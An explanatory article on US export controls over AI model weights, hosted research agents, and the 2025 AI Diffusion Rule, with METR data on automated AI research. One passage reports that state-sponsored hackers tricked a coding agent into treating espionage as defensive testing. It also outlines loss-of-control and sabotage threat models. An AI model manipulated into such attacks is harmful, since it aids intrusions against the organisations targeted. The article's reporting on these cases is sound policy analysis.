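# Government controls on AI model weights and automated AI research

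## What is being controlled and how export control works

Government controls on AI models and AI research restrict who may hold, use or build the most capable AI systems. Governments usually use export law, which requires a company to get a license before it sends certain goods, files or know-how to foreigners. They have also tried or debated limits on rented computing power, state ownership of developers, official secrecy, and orders that cut off foreign users.

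In the best-known case, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI developer, to get licenses before any foreign person used its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) treat the United States and China as the only producers of such models and estimate that the two countries account for about 90% of the computing power behind them. People in other countries use the leading models on terms that a foreign government can change within days.

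### Four things a government might control

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called model weights, plus a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The developer trains the model by running it on huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its output. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a hard drive. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run and retrain the model, and the developer cannot take the file back. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights. Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the weights of their best models, so those are called closed-weight models.

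Customers of a closed-weight model buy remote access to it. They send requests over the internet, and the developer's computers run the model and return the answers. The weights stay on those computers, and the developer can monitor the traffic, refuse a request or close an account. A customer can still reproduce some of the model's ability by collecting a great many answers and training another model on them, a technique called distillation.

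Computing power means specialized chips, usually thousands of them in a data center. Running a finished model takes far less of it than training a new one. Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries could run models at home, but only a handful could train them at the leaders' pace, since costs at the leading edge grow 2- to 3.5-fold each year. Chips are physical objects that customs officers can count, but customers can also rent them over the internet without any chip crossing a border.

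That leaves the knowledge of how to build models: training methods, choices of data, and the record of which experiments failed. It is in employees' heads, internal documents and published papers, and developers guard it closely. When METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined research inside Anthropic in autumn 2026, the company cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

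A laboratory outside the United States that rents an American company's AI system to run its experiments needs remote access to the system, and computing power only for the experiments themselves. It never receives the weights and doesn't need to know how they were made, so a rule that covers only weights would not affect it.

If the laboratory wants a system that nobody else can switch off, it needs a copy of the weights, whether downloaded, licensed or stolen, enough chips to run them, and engineers who can keep the model running. It does not need an account with the developer or the knowledge to train a leading model.

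The laboratory can also build its own AI researcher. It then needs neither existing weights nor access to someone else's model, but it does need the knowledge and much more computing power. Distillation makes this cheaper. The laboratory uses remote access to collect a model's answers, then trains its own model on them and ends up with its own weights. A government that wants to deny the laboratory an AI researcher therefore has to consider weights, access, knowledge and computing power, and the legal tools for each are quite different.

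### What research agents can do

A research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks, such as writing code, running experiments and analyzing results, with little human help. The standard yardstick for such systems comes from METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, that it completes half the time. METR estimated it by fitting a curve to the results:

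p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Reaching 80% reliability requires shorter tasks. If β is 1, t must be a quarter of h.

In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

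The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's earlier analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

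Agents are weaker at tasks that a computer can't score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. But models are improving at these tasks too. METR rated the newest ones "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

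AI agents' results in daily work are more modest than their benchmark scores. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company wants a full automated researcher by March 2028. Its staff still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The November installment of *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often the agents succeed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding jobs on the software that runs finished models.

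Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that the benchmark trends are misleading. At 80% reliability, the task lengths the trends imply are 33 times what OpenAI measured internally and 41 times what Google did. Some of that gap may come from employees' tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, a 27-hour horizon on tidy tasks does not show that a model can work unsupervised for 27 hours in a real laboratory.

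Governments have more reason to care about these systems than about other successful software because a model that speeds up AI research also speeds up the making of its own successor, which may speed up research further. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. A good accounting program, by comparison, only makes accountants faster. If two laboratories start level and agents let one work twice as fast as the other, after a year it will be a full year ahead, measured at the slower laboratory's pace, and will also have better agents. The slower laboratory could narrow the gap by using the same agents, so access to them matters more than access to accounting software.

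There is some evidence that the loop has begun. METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR also found that most of the acceleration is probably due to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

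A small pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides similar evidence. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task suits the models well because timing the script measures the result. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise by less than its figures for code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

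### How US export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the Commerce Department's main authority over "dual-use" exports, meaning civilian goods and technology with military uses, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Exporters apply these regulations by working through a series of questions.

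BIS's *Part 734* sets out which items the export rules cover. They cover everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is now, and some foreign-made items. For most destinations, a foreign product is covered if controlled US parts or software make up more than 25% of its value. The threshold is 10% for a few embargoed countries, and for some products any amount of controlled US content is enough. The foreign direct product rule also covers certain items that a foreign company makes with specified US technology, or in a plant that is a product of such technology. This rule allows the US government to regulate a chip that a Taiwanese factory sells to a Chinese buyer.

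The rules don't cover published information and software, or the results of fundamental research, which BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* describes as work whose results are "ordinarily published and shared broadly within the scientific community." A published paper on a new training method can therefore go anywhere. The government can require a license to export knowledge of how to build models only while its owner keeps it private. There is a good argument that open weights qualify for the same exclusion as other published material.

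**Is the item on the list?** The Commerce Control List gives each controlled item a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit is the item's category and the letter is its type. The entry BIS wrote for closed model weights in January 2025 was ECCN 4E091, where 4 means computers and E means technology. Items that are subject to the rules but have no entry of their own are classed as EAR99. This class includes most ordinary goods, and items in it usually need no license.

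Each entry on the control list gives the reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability, and these determine which destinations require a license. The same chip may therefore need a license for one country but not another. BIS also sorts countries into groups. The most important for AI is Country Group D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

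License exceptions let a company export without applying for a license if the export meets certain conditions. For example, BIS's *15 CFR 740.13* (2016) allows this for bug fixes and some mass-market software. Without an exception, the exporter files an application that describes the item, the recipient and the intended use. BIS consults other departments, chiefly Defense, State and Energy, and then approves the application, approves it with conditions or refuses it. For many controls, BIS announces in advance whether it leans toward approval or refusal, and a "presumption of denial" comes close to a ban.

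Part 744 of the EAR can require a license because of who will use an item or what they will use it for, even if the item would otherwise need none. It covers exports for weapons of mass destruction, for military intelligence in certain countries, and to companies and institutions on BIS's Entity List. Many of these controls depend on what the exporter knows, and the rules count awareness of a high probability as knowledge. A chip maker therefore has to learn about the buyer, while a company that offers remote access would have to learn what thousands of customers are doing with their accounts.

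These controls apply when something is exported, and the EAR counts more than shipments as exports. Sending a file abroad is an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export, called a deemed export, and the rules treat it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a laboratory in San Francisco hires a Chinese citizen on a work visa, it needs a license before showing that employee any technology that requires a license for China. Someone with a US green card does not count as a foreign person. An engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

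"Release" means an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or a spoken or written exchange of it with one. Sharing a password counts in the same way if the sender knows it will give access to controlled technology without the required authorization. A company may keep unclassified technology on a foreign server without exporting it, provided that strong end-to-end encryption protects the data, nobody else has the key, and the company does not deliberately store it in a D:5 country. This helps with storing backup copies of weights but much less with running a model, because the computer normally has to decrypt the weights first.

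These definitions fit some of the four objects better than others. Chips fit easily because they are ordinary goods. Weights are a file, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving a foreigner access to them is probably a release of technology. Remote access is harder to classify because the user sees only answers, and lawyers dispute whether it is an export. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR, so an export license for chips does not by itself determine who may rent them.

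BIS normally changes its controls by publishing a rule that binds every exporter. It can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which requires the company to get a license for specified transactions, such as all sales of a certain chip to a certain customer. The item need not be on the control list, and the company's competitors may continue to sell it. The government does not publish the letters. According to Just Security, Commerce has used them fairly regularly for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment bound for China, often as a precursor to a public rule.

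## The security argument against selling research agents abroad

A government usually controls an export because of what the buyer could do with the item itself. Centrifuge parts can enrich uranium, so they need a license. The argument for controlling research agents takes a longer route. A foreign laboratory would use the agents to build better AI of its own, and its government could then use that AI for war or espionage. The argument has five premises:

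1. Research agents speed up AI progress.
2. AI progress gives a country military and intelligence advantages.
3. A foreign laboratory that buys the use of research agents gets part of the speed-up.
4. The seller cannot reliably tell what the buyer does with the agents, or stop the uses it objects to.
5. The lead that the seller's country loses is worth more than the revenue it earns.

If all five are true, the seller should refuse the sale or its government should forbid it.

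Few people argue for a ban on research agents specifically. Most published arguments concern chips, weights or access to models in general, and most aim at China. Proponents state the first two premises outright, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, states the third about Chinese laboratories. The fourth and fifth are partly a reconstruction. Anthropic has said that barred customers get around its rules, which is narrower than the fourth premise, and the best-known statement of the fifth is about chips. Concern about cyberattacks has also influenced actual policy more than concern about automated research has. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* (2026) traces the US order of June 2026 partly to suspicion that Chinese groups could use American models to attack US infrastructure.

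### What the proponents want

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has come closest to making the whole argument. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defined powerful AI as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on a task for weeks and runs in millions of copies. In January 2025, he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI systems would eventually help make smarter ones, so "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage."

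A year later, Amodei thought the process had begun. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that AI was producing much of Anthropic's code and might be only one or two years from building the next generation of AI by itself. Whoever leads at that point may gain a "runaway advantage," and he wanted to make sure the leader was not an authoritarian country. He listed chips, chip-making tools and data centers as the things nobody should sell to the Chinese Communist Party.

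Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed that independent testers examine every model above a threshold of training compute for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and "automated R&D that could accelerate these other risks." The government could block the release of a model whose risks it found unacceptable. A block would apply to all customers, not only foreign ones. Amodei also proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny both to adversaries, and use AI-driven research, among other things, for its common defense. Under this plan, an allied laboratory that wants research agents should presumably get them.

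Anthropic's *2028* makes the same distinction. It asks the US government to tighten chip controls and restrict Chinese laboratories' access to American models, but also to promote exports of American AI to the rest of the world. The aim is a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028; Anthropic estimates the present lead at several months or more. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies because Chinese laboratories offer cheaper rivals to its products, although it also loses sales by refusing Chinese-owned customers.

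Amodei gave another reason for wanting a lead when Jordan Schneider interviewed him in early 2025. He said that if the two countries are level at every stage, both will have reason to keep advancing the technology and nothing will restrain either of them. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead could stop to test the technology without falling behind.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept the first two premises but recommend something quite different. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research that runs without people, and estimate that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. A state that achieved this alone might gain a "strategic monopoly" on power.

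For that reason, Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any such project before it finishes, first by hacking and if necessary by attacking data centers. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They would deny access mainly to terrorists and other rogue actors, whom threats may not deter. They consider it implausible to keep secrets from a superpower. Trying could take years and would drive out foreign staff, and at most US AI companies more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals. Their reasoning supports keeping research agents from terrorists much more than it supports keeping them from Beijing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started in 2024 from similar premises and concluded that the US government should run a national project to stay ahead.

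### Research agents speed up AI progress

The best outside evidence for the first premise is METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic advance about twice as fast as they used to. The company's own figures, which measure staff output, are larger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent guessed that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model at the time, as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because developers tend to overestimate such gains.

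The most dramatic results come from tasks that a computer can score. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 sped up the code about threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

In a more open-ended project, agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

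AI models are still uneven at judging what to try next in research. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked its models for a better next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

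Making some parts of research faster does not speed up the whole by the same factor. If coding takes half of a project's time and agents make it instantaneous, the project finishes only twice as fast. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, already affects Anthropic, whose staff now struggle to review all the code that its agents write. So the first premise looks true for the leading laboratories, but their speed-up seems nearer to METR's factor of two than to the eightfold rise in code.

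### AI progress gives a country military and intelligence advantages

Amodei compares a country that is three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. He reasons that a country with 100 million artificial geniuses could assign ten million to military strategy, ten million to weapons research, and so on. Hendrycks and colleagues say the resulting weapons might include a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure all at once, sensors that locate nuclear submarines, and a missile defense that prevents retaliation. Nobody has built any of these or knows how many months ahead in AI a country would need to be to do so.

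Anthropic points out that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The company thinks a government could field a new capability of this sort within weeks of it appearing in a model. It also argues that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Mythos Preview, which finds and combines software vulnerabilities on its own, the Chinese government would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure.

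Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, doubt that being first with a model matters so much. They compare AI to electricity and expect national success to depend on how widely and safely industry adopts it. China also leads in much of the physical equipment. For example, it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and is on course for about 45% of global manufacturing value by 2030.

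This objection is strong for drones, which have to be manufactured, but much weaker for hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 test in which British and American government institutes tried Kimi K3 on 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of a web browser that runs scripts. The best closed-weight models ran code of their own choosing in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. The testers had switched off the closed-weight models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them. But if Chinese models really trail by only several months, a lag that short can still matter a great deal in hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords, and that AI does not yet break into systems with sound basic security.

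### A foreign laboratory gets part of the speed-up

Suppose two laboratories start level. The following figures are an illustration and not an estimate. Call the speed of AI progress without research agents the ordinary pace. With agents, the leader advances at three times that pace. The rival has none and advances at the ordinary pace. After a year the leader has made 36 months of ordinary progress and the rival 12, so they are 24 ordinary months apart. In general, if L is the leader's pace and R the rival's, the gap that opens in a year is

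gap = 12 × (L − R) months

If the leader's country sells research agents to a rival and they double the rival's pace, the rival makes 24 months of ordinary progress in 12 months. The gap is then 12 months, instead of the 24 it would have been without the sale.

The sale looks even worse in calendar time. Without agents, the rival would need another 24 months to reach the leader's year-end position. With them, it has only 12 months of work left at the normal pace and works twice as fast, so it gets there in six months.

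Those figures assume that the rival has enough chips. Much of AI research consists of running experiments, and a laboratory that is short of computing power spends much of its time waiting for them. Let w be the share of research time that goes on such waiting, which agents cannot shorten, and let agents do everything else a times faster. By Amdahl's law, the rival's pace becomes

R = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/a)

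If a is 3 and the rival waits a quarter of the time, its pace doubles, as above. If it waits half the time, the same agents raise its pace only 1.5-fold.

| Rival's position | Rival's pace | Gap after one year, in ordinary months | Calendar months to reach the leader's year-end level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| Agents, a quarter of time spent waiting | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Agents, half of time spent waiting | 1.5 | 18 | 12 |
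| Agents, three quarters of time spent waiting | 1.2 | 21.6 | 18 |

Better agents do not solve this problem, because a laboratory that spends half its time waiting can at most double its pace, however fast its agents are.

The leader's pace matters as much as the rival's. Tripling is at the top of METR's range for Anthropic. At METR's central estimate, a doubling, the gap would grow by 12 months a year without a sale, and agents that doubled the rival's pace would stop the gap from growing.

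Chinese laboratories seem to be short of chips. Kyle Chan testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that limited access to computing power holds them back, especially startups. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main chip designer, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But Chinese companies can rent access to chips that they cannot buy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they used over the internet.

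Proponents' argument for chip controls is in tension with their argument against selling research agents abroad. Anthropic defends the controls by arguing that algorithmic advances come from experiments, which need computing power, so Chinese ingenuity cannot make up for missing chips. But if chips are such a bottleneck, research agents should help a Chinese laboratory only a little. Amodei also says that countries with large data centers can run leading models without gaining the ability to advance the frontier. That claim will be hard to defend once models build their successors, which he expects within a year or two.

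There are two ways to reconcile these positions. First, agents may save computing power by writing more efficient code and choosing better experiments, which would make w smaller. The 52-fold speed-up on small training scripts suggests some room for that, although Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a real-world training speed-up. Second, a research agent that the buyer uses remotely runs on the seller's chips. The buyer can then keep its own scarce chips for experiments, so selling the agent amounts to lending the buyer some computing power.

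The effect of a sale also depends on what the buyer would use instead. If a Chinese-made agent would have raised the rival's pace to 1.5, selling an American one that raises it to 2 narrows the gap by six months instead of 12. Substitutes are improving, and Chinese laboratories can train their own models on American models' answers. But laboratories that already had equally good tools would have little reason to use American ones, and Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories evade its rules and use its models "as tools to accelerate their own AI R&D."

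The security argument includes no estimate of how much foreign buyers would gain from research agents. The speed-ups at Anthropic come from the company's own staff, who have unreleased models, large amounts of computing power, and colleagues who built the tools. METR's pilot compared only two models on a single task. None of these studies measures how much faster research goes at an outside laboratory that buys access, let alone at a foreign one with few chips. It is plausible that foreign buyers would gain, but the size of the gain is a guess, and so is the harm a sale would do to security.

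### The seller cannot reliably police the buyer

A company that cannot tell what customers do with its product can instead restrict who can buy it. American AI companies already do this. OpenAI does not offer its products in China, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Anthropic also restricted customers by location at first, refusing companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

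Some groups in those countries got around the location restrictions by using Anthropic's models through subsidiaries they had set up elsewhere, according to a company statement quoted by RTÉ. In September 2025, Anthropic therefore began refusing any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever the customer operates. For example, it would refuse a Singapore company that is 60% owned by a Chinese company.

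Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports that Anthropic restricted Chinese-owned firms' access to its services to keep a US adversary from advancing in AI and threatening national security. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* adds that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data and work with intelligence agencies, and that the companies could also use Anthropic's models to speed up their own AI development, for example by distillation. According to the Financial Times, which The Decoder cites, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected.

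This is the closest thing in practice to a ban on selling research agents abroad, but it is both broader and narrower than the argument requires. A Chinese-owned game studio in Singapore loses access even if it does no AI research, while a French or Emirati laboratory trying to build a leading model keeps it. The rule makes sense if the worry is what the Chinese government could make a company do, but much less if the worry is foreign AI research in general.

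Restrictions on these sales are difficult to enforce. Anthropic says that laboratories in China open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers. Just Security reports that OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. The committee concluded that Chinese actors obtain models, chips and tools through both legal and illegal channels.

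The main objection to the fourth premise is that a developer can monitor a hosted model and switch it off, but cannot do this with chips or weights it has sold. Monitoring does catch some misuse. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on about 30 organizations. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the operators had tricked the model into treating the attacks as tests of defenses, and that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. A few of the break-ins had succeeded before Anthropic detected the group.

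AI research would be harder to recognize than hacking. Training a model to forecast electricity demand takes much the same code as the early experiments for a rival to Claude, and neither is suspicious. A very large project would be noticeable because of its scale, but a laboratory could spread its work over many accounts, or run the experiments elsewhere using code the agent wrote.

Cutting off access is quick but imprecise. The June 2026 order concerned only foreign users, but every customer lost the two models. After a cut-off, the buyer still keeps the code that the agent has written and the results of its experiments. In the illustration above, if the seller cuts the rival off after six months at double pace, the rival still ends the year six months of ordinary progress ahead of where it would have been without the sale.

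The fourth premise is therefore much stronger for weights than for hosted agents. With a hosted agent, the developer can limit how much a buyer gains if it knows who the buyer is. In most of the known failures, the developer did not establish who the buyer was.

### The lost lead is worth more than the revenue

The best-known statement of this premise is about chips. Some Americans want to sell chips to China so that the world comes to rely on American technology. Amodei likens this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Applying the comparison to research agents is a reconstruction, and it has to account for two differences. The seller can later cut off access to a hosted agent, and the agent's value to the buyer depends on how many chips the buyer has.

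The leader can also spend the revenue on its own research. Anthropic counts American laboratories' income and access to capital among their main advantages over Chinese ones. Suppose again that the rival spends three quarters of its time waiting for experiments, so that buying agents raises its pace from 1 to 1.2. The sale then narrows the gap by 2.4 ordinary months a year. If the leader spends the income on chips and its pace rises from 3 to 3.2, the gap returns to 24 months, the same as without the sale. If the rival has plenty of chips and doubles its pace, the leader would have to go from 3 to 4 to keep the gap at 24 months, and one customer's payments probably wouldn't fund that large an increase.

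Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, argues for spreading AI so widely that other countries come to depend on it, rather than guarding it. Customers who build their work around American agents would find it hard to switch and would have less reason to pay for alternatives. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the chip controls show the risk of withholding technology, because the controls pushed China to build a cheaper, more self-sufficient set of AI technologies and give it away. They point out that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

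That shows demand for cheap open-weight models, but not that chip controls created it. As Anthropic notes, China was investing heavily in its own chips years before the controls began. The dependence argument also has a problem, because dependence is useful to Washington mainly as a way to threaten to cut customers off, and using that threat makes customers leave. Several allied governments and companies began looking for alternatives soon after the June 2026 order.

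The dependence argument is also weakest for the buyers that worry Amodei most. A leading Chinese laboratory would be unlikely to give up its own models because American agents were on sale, and would instead use the agents to improve those models. A hospital or bank in Brazil might well come to depend on American agents, and its use of them would do little for Chinese AI research.

Allies raise a different problem, because they need the same models for defense. Many allied governments were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems when the June order came, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. An ally that loses such a model becomes easier to attack, so cutting off allies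 hurts American security as well as American sales.

A government could avoid this drawback by forbidding only research use, provided the seller can distinguish it from defensive use. This is difficult because the models that find flaws in a browser also speed up training code, and much of the work looks alike from outside. If the seller can tell the two uses apart, the fourth premise is false and the sale can go ahead under conditions. Otherwise, the government has to choose between allies' defenses and its own lead, customer by customer or country by country.

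## The 2025 US control on closed model weights

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration introduced export controls on model weights that varied by country. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send the weights of the largest closed models anywhere abroad. It waived this requirement, under certain conditions, for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories. It also put advanced chips under worldwide licensing.

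The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply it. The weights control was therefore never tested, and it can be judged only by its text and by how AI has developed since.

### Which models needed a license

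The new entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091, covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". Parameters are the weights and other values a model learns. Operations are the arithmetic steps in the main training run and in all later training, such as fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and clean the data.

A note to the entry shows how to estimate the number. Take a simple layer of a network with N weights. To process one piece of training data, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the results, which takes 2N operations. It then works backward through the layer to find out how to adjust each weight, which takes another 4N. Each piece of data therefore costs 6N operations, and a data set of D pieces costs

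C = 6 × N × D

For a language model, the pieces of data are tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model with 400 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations to train, so it falls below the threshold and can go abroad without a license under this entry. With 50 trillion tokens, the same design takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations and needs a license. This design crosses the threshold at about 42 trillion tokens. The two models' weight files are the same size and run on the same computers.

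The shortcut assumes that every weight is used to process every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and N is then roughly the number used. Training a model that has 2 trillion weights but uses 100 billion per token takes only about 3 × 10^25 operations for 50 trillion tokens. The control would not have restricted that model's export, although it is five times as large as the controlled model above.

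Without a special provision, a company could have used distillation to pass a controlled model's ability to a small model, and then exported the small one. To address this, BIS required developers to add operations to a model's total if more than 10% of its training operations used unpublished data from a single other model. They had to add the operations that generated the data and, if the generating model's weights were unpublished, the operations that trained that model.

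Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^25 operations to train a small model, and a fifth of them train it on answers from a closed model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The small model's total is at least 1.4 × 10^26, so it needs a license. If only a twentieth of the operations had used those answers, the total would have stayed at 2 × 10^25. The 10% threshold for counting the closed model's operations is arbitrary, but this provision is the only part of the rule that seriously addresses distillation.

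### Open models and the moving threshold

The entry did not cover weights that the developer had published. A company needed a license to sell one copy of a large model to a bank in Brazil, but it needed no license to publish the same model's weights for anyone to download.

BIS had practical reasons for exempting open weights. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. Small research groups use them to study safety and develop defenses against cyberattacks, and small companies use them to build products such as translation software. BIS kept the option to reconsider if the risks grew.

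A published model that a company trained further also stayed outside the entry unless the extra training used more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher. BIS's explanatory preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the entry is the regulation. If a company in Texas added 2 × 10^25 operations to a published model trained with 9 × 10^25, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would be over the threshold, but the company could export the result without a license because the extra training was within the limit. If it added 4 × 10^25 instead, it would need a license.

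Another exclusion concerned closed models that were no better than what anyone could download. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal the weights of a closed model if a stronger open one was available. Its preamble describes the exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model." The entry itself compares numbers of operations. It asks how many operations the most efficient published methods would need to produce a model as capable as the best open one, judged by a set of widely used benchmarks. Closed models that used fewer operations than that were exempt. In effect, the threshold was

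T = the larger of 10^26 and C(open)

where C(open) is the number of operations needed to match the best open model. If C(open) reached 3 × 10^26, the closed model that used 1.2 × 10^26 would no longer need a license.

A model trained with more operations is not always more capable. A developer with better secret methods could build a closed model that beat every open one with fewer than C(open) operations, and the exclusion would still apply. A license would still be required for a model that inefficient training had pushed above C(open), even if it was worse than the free alternatives. To give exporters certainty, BIS also specified that C(open) should not fall when training methods improved, so the threshold could rise but never drop below 10^26.

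The rule also gave foreign developers some influence over an American export threshold. If it had stayed in force, a Chinese company that published a strong enough model, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3 in July 2026, could have released some American closed models from control. This follows from BIS's reasoning, since controlling a model achieves little when a better one is freely available. But the control would then have lasted only as long as open models stayed well behind closed ones.

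### Weights made abroad

The rule extended US jurisdiction to some models trained abroad through a new foreign direct product rule, so a laboratory in Paris that trained a model in Norway could need US permission to sell it. The rule treated a data center as a plant and its advanced chips as major components of the plant. If those chips were on the US control list and subject to the EAR, the weights of any closed model above the threshold trained there were too. Fine-tuning the model later on other chips did not change this.

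BIS argued that nobody could carry out 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made directly with US technology. The rule therefore covered most closed models trained with that many operations, wherever their developers were.

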